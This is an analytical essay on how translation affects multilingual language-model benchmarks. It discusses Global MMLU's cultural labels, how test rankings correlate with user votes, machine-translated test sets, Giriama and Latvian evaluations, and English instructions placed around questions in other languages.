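Unlike Belebele, which supplies the facts needed to answer its questions, MMLU tests what a model already knows. It consists of multiple-choice exam questions in English on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492 according to the children's rhyme. The answer is "blue", which an English speaker can get from the rhyme with "two". *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025) includes a version in Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast, with options meaning calm, blue, windy and really big. A Giriama speaker who has never heard the English rhyme has no clue to the answer.

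In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) measured how many MMLU questions require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. At least three people labeled each of 2,850 English questions, 50 from each subject. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them chose the same tag. This gave 792 sensitive questions (28%) and 2,058 that the researchers call culturally agnostic. Of the sensitive questions, 64.5% had a tag for North America and 20.4% had one for Europe.

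Under the guidelines' broad definition, philosophical concepts counted as cultural knowledge, and miles and gallons counted as regional knowledge. The two groups also differ greatly in subject.

| Subjects | All 2,850 questions | Sensitive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 927 |
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 208 |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 392 |
| Medicine, business and other | 650 | 119 | 531 |

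Singh and colleagues then applied the labels to translations of the same questions in 41 other languages. Professionals had translated or corrected 14 of these versions, and volunteers had corrected part of 11 more. The other 16 were Google Translate output.

### What moved by 3.7 and 7.3 places

In each language, Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models by their scores on all 2,850 questions, then compared that ranking with one based only on the neutral questions and one based only on the sensitive ones. The introduction to their paper reports an average shift of 3.7 positions on neutral questions and 7.3 on sensitive ones. Their detailed tables show that these figures add up the movements of all 14 models in a language, although the introduction reads as though a typical model moved that far.

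| Average per language | Neutral questions | Sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models that changed place, of 14 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Places moved, all models together | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Places moved per model | 0.26 | 0.52 |

A swap between two neighbouring models counts as two places moved, so 7.3 amounts to between three and four swaps. Chinese had the most movement. On its sensitive questions, 12 models moved a total of 16 places.

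The sensitive ranking would probably have moved more even if the labels had been random. If every question counts equally, a model's overall accuracy $a$ is a weighted average of its accuracy on sensitive questions $s$ and on neutral questions $n$:

$$a = \frac{792\,s + 2058\,n}{2850}, \quad\text{so}\quad s - a = -2.6\,(n - a)$$

A model that scores 60% overall and 59% on culturally neutral questions must score 62.6% on culturally sensitive ones. The sensitive score is always 2.6 times as far from the overall score as the neutral score, because there are fewer sensitive questions. The larger ranking changes on sensitive questions are therefore weak evidence that culture affects how models rank. Splitting the questions at random many times and ranking the models on each split would show how much change to expect by chance.

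Subject matter is another explanation for some of the changes. Qwen 2.5 7B fell three places on sensitive questions in Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish. It may know less about American culture than its rivals, or it may be better at mathematics than at humanities. Translation can't explain all the changes, since the English rankings moved by four places on each group of questions.

A smaller set, Global-MMLU Lite, has 200 sensitive and 200 neutral questions per language, drawn in similar numbers from subjects that contain both kinds. Models scored higher on sensitive questions than on neutral ones in the full set but lower in the smaller one, so balancing the subjects reversed the result. Compared with the rankings, this is better evidence that questions dependent on Western knowledge are harder for models in other languages.

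Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores for the two groups separately, and point out that they added no new questions. A high score on the neutral questions in Swahili would show that a model can do chemistry in Swahili, but neither group of questions can show whether the model knows anything about Tanzania.

### Local exams and users' votes

Wu and colleagues compared test results with the opinions of users. They ranked 30 language models using the votes cast by the end of 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They then calculated the rank correlation between that ranking and the models' ranking on each test. The table gives most of their results for Chinese.

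| Test | How the Chinese version was made | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM, school mathematics | Translated from English | 0.86 |
| ARC, school science | Translated from English | 0.82 |
| CMMLU, exams in many subjects | Taken from Chinese exams | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | Translated from English | 0.55 |
| Global MMLU | Translated from English | 0.49 |
| MMLU, earlier machine translation | Translated from English | 0.47 |

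Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that localised benchmarks correlate much better with local judgements (0.68) than translated ones do (0.47). The first figure comes from one test in one language, and two translated tests in that language had higher correlations. Both figures are also imprecise because they are based on only 30 models. By a standard approximation, 0.68 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.84, and 0.47 with one from about 0.14 to 0.71. Because the same models took both tests, the difference is somewhat more certain than these ranges suggest.

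Comparing MMLU in English with the votes of English speakers would have been a better control. If that correlation were also about 0.5, the cause would be MMLU's subject matter or the habits of voters, who may care more about a clear answer than about knowledge of law. The 30 models are also a narrow group. All have downloadable weights, none has more than about 32 billion parameters, and the commercial models that most people use are missing.

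A second comparison, for Korean, found a smaller gap. Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, cite a correlation with human rankings of 0.94 for KMMLU, an MMLU-style test built for Korean, and 0.86 for a translated MMLU. They call this clear statistical confirmation that translation is not enough, which is too strong for a difference of 0.08. Still, the test built for the language did better than the translated one in both comparisons, and I know of no published comparison of this kind with the opposite result.

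Lillepalu and Alumäe built a benchmark entirely from Estonian sources, including national exams, radio news and the cards of an Estonian quiz game. One card asks on which island Nargen Opera usually gives its concerts, a question unlikely to appear in a translated American exam. People also compared the models' answers to open-ended questions, and their ratings had moderate to high correlations with the benchmark scores, depending on the dataset. This shows that scores on local questions can agree with people's judgments, but not that they agree better than scores on translated questions, since the benchmark contains no translated tests.

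### Machine translation into 198 languages

Writing local exams for hundreds of languages would be slow and expensive, so some researchers have translated existing tests instead. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) used Meta's NLLB system to translate four English tests into 198 languages. In these tests, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, which cause or effect is more plausible, or which ending fits a story.

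Each test already had human translations in 6 to 14 languages, 25 in total across the tests, so the researchers could compare human and machine translations. Scores differed by about 2.6 points on average, but some gaps were wider. Aya-101, a model trained on 101 languages, got 90% of the story endings right in the human Russian translation and 82% in the machine translation. In Haitian Creole, the older model XLM-R scored higher on the machine translation of the cause-and-effect test (57%) than on the human translation (50%).

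Their main finding concerns which languages developers choose to test. The table gives average accuracy on the machine-translated questions, first for the low-resource languages in each original test and then for all the low-resource languages they covered. Which languages count as low-resource for a model depends on its training data.

| Model | Cause and effect | Story endings | Does one sentence follow? |
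|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 66.4 → 61.7 | 74.1 → 69.9 | 74.4 → 71.9 |
| BLOOMZ | 63.0 → 54.3 | 79.4 → 64.5 | 70.9 → 68.3 |
| Aya-101 | 82.8 → 79.8 | 85.5 → 86.4 | 73.5 → 75.5 |

The usual selection made performance look better in seven of the nine cases. Rajaee and colleagues report an overstatement of up to 8.7 points, but the gap for BLOOMZ on story endings is 14.9 points. For Aya-101, which was trained on more languages than BLOOMZ, the usual selection made performance look slightly worse in two of the three averages.

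Poor translation could cause part of the drop. NLLB's output matched human translations less well in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so the questions in the added languages may be worse, in addition to the models being weaker in those languages. The comparison with human translations can't rule this out, because human versions exist mainly for languages that machines translate fairly well. All three models are old by 2026 standards.

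The researchers also trained XLM-R on English examples of each task before testing it in other languages, which was normal practice at the time. In 2021, Iulia Turc and colleagues at Google found that German or Russian often worked better than English as the training language, even when the training examples were machine-translated from English. The choice of training language matters less for recent models, which people usually test without extra training on the task.

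### Giriama and Latvian

Rajaee and colleagues could include only languages that NLLB translates, which leaves out Giriama, a language with about 700,000 speakers. Etori and colleagues wanted to translate 112 randomly chosen MMLU questions into Giriama, but translation systems kept mistaking it for Swahili, so a native speaker with long experience as a translator did the work. For Latvian, the researchers used a free translation service and had a fluent speaker correct the output.

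| Average accuracy of six models | |
|---|---|
| English | 83.6% |
| Latvian, machine translation corrected by a person | 74.3% |
| Latvian, machine translation alone | 71.3% |
| Giriama, human translation | 47.6% |

Correcting the Latvian made no statistically significant difference, which agrees with the small average gaps in the larger study. The Giriama result is harder to interpret. One person translated all the questions, and the researchers describe no second check, so some of the 36-point fall from English could come from mistakes or from spellings the models had rarely seen. With 112 questions, each model's score is also uncertain by about nine points either way, but neither problem is likely to explain most of the fall. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 64.3% in Giriama and 87.5% in English.

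Another pivot language wouldn't have solved the software problem, but it might make it easier to find more translators, since Swahili is widely spoken on the Kenyan coast.

### When translated questions favour some models

Machine translation can also raise scores. Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the culturally sensitive questions in three languages. In French, models generally did better on the human versions. In Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did much better on the machine versions. The researchers suspect that models' training text in low-resource languages is mostly machine-translated, so the machine-translated test is more like what they were trained on. If so, a developer who relied on that test would overestimate how well the models understand Yoruba written by people.

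Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether translation can change a comparison between two models. They took 250 prompts that people had written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese or Turkish, and used software to translate each one into another language and back. GPT-4o then judged whether Aya Expanse 8B or Gemma 2 9B gave the better answer. They reported that Aya's lead, the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost, was 0.18 on the original prompts and 0.32 on the translated ones.

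The size of the increase depended on the translator, with an average change of 0.02 for Google Translate, 0.05 for Command A, 0.06 for NLLB and 0.14 for Aya Expanse 32B. The rise from 0.18 to 0.32 appears to be the Aya Expanse 32B result, where the translator was a larger version of the winning model, Aya Expanse 8B. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that the 8B model handles the quirks of translated text better because it was trained on more of it. Using an independent translation system would remove the link between the translator and the winning model, and the effect was small with Google Translate.

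Safety tests depend on translation too. In 2025, AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries, led by Singapore's institute, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and intellectual property. One lesson was that translations need to fit the local context. For example, hardly anyone in Tanzania would write a literal Swahili translation of a request to misuse someone's Social Security number. If a model refused it, developers would learn little about how the model handles a request to misuse a Tanzanian identity card.

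### English instructions around other languages

In *The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2024) use the term "mixed prompt" for a prompt that combines English instructions with a question in another language, such as Yoruba. Their main example is AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in African languages. Its prompts use English to describe the model as highly knowledgeable, name the subject, and label the question and choices. The exam question and its four possible answers are in the African language.

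Poelman and de Lhoneux argue that a score on such a prompt measures several things besides exam knowledge in the target language:

- following instructions in English
- switching between two languages in a way that bilingual people don't
- switching between scripts, if the language is Amharic
- coping with bad English, because the instruction itself contains a grammatical mistake

Whether a test should mix English instructions with text in another language depends on what the developer wants to know. A company that sorts Turkish news by topic can write its instructions in English and only needs to know whether the sorting works. But someone who speaks only Turkish needs a model that understands Turkish instructions, which a mixed prompt doesn't test.

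Bandarkar and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat on the same Belebele questions in 89 languages, comparing instructions in English with instructions machine-translated into the language of the question.

| | English instructions | Translated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 44.9% | 38.7% |
| Languages with at least 70% accuracy | 3 | 7 |

The model's average score was higher with English instructions, but it reached 70% in more languages with translated ones. In about 25 languages, mostly ones in which the model already did badly, translated instructions brought its score below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have been unable to interpret the instructions, or the translation program may have garbled them. Translated instructions helped most in languages in which the model was already strong.

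Developers don't agree on which language to use for the instructions that accompany a test. Singh and colleagues wrote them in the language of the question, while Rajaee and colleagues wrote them in English for BLOOMZ and Aya-101. Two published scores for the same language may therefore differ because of the instructions, which aren't part of the test itself.

### Why researchers keep translating

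Some tests are translated from languages other than English. In 2021, Abteen Ebrahimi and colleagues released AmericasNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another in ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, including Guaraní, Quechua and Aymara. They had it translated from Spanish so that translators who didn't know English could do the work, and Portuguese later served the same purpose in Mozambique. The Spanish text was itself translated from an English test, so the sentences were still about the same things as the English ones.

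The main argument for translation is that every language gets the same questions. If a model scores 80% on Estonian exams and 65% on Korean ones, it may be better at Estonian, or the Korean exams may be harder. Bandarkar and colleagues wrote Belebele's questions once and translated them so that scores could be compared directly. They also chose multiple-choice questions over questions that require copying an answer from the passage, because grammatical differences between languages affect copying more. Many of Belebele's languages had no other reading test.

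Using the same questions in every language makes comparison easier, but it doesn't make the questions equally hard. The Columbus question is easy in English and close to a guess in Giriama. Local exams can show which of two models knows more about Estonia, but not whether a model is better in Estonian than in Korean.

A test could serve both purposes if people in many countries wrote questions in their own languages and translators put every question into all the others. A model tested in Korean would then get questions about both Korea and Estonia, for example, and developers could score the local and foreign questions separately. BOUQuET's linguists built a translation test this way from eight original languages, although they used English as the bridge between them.
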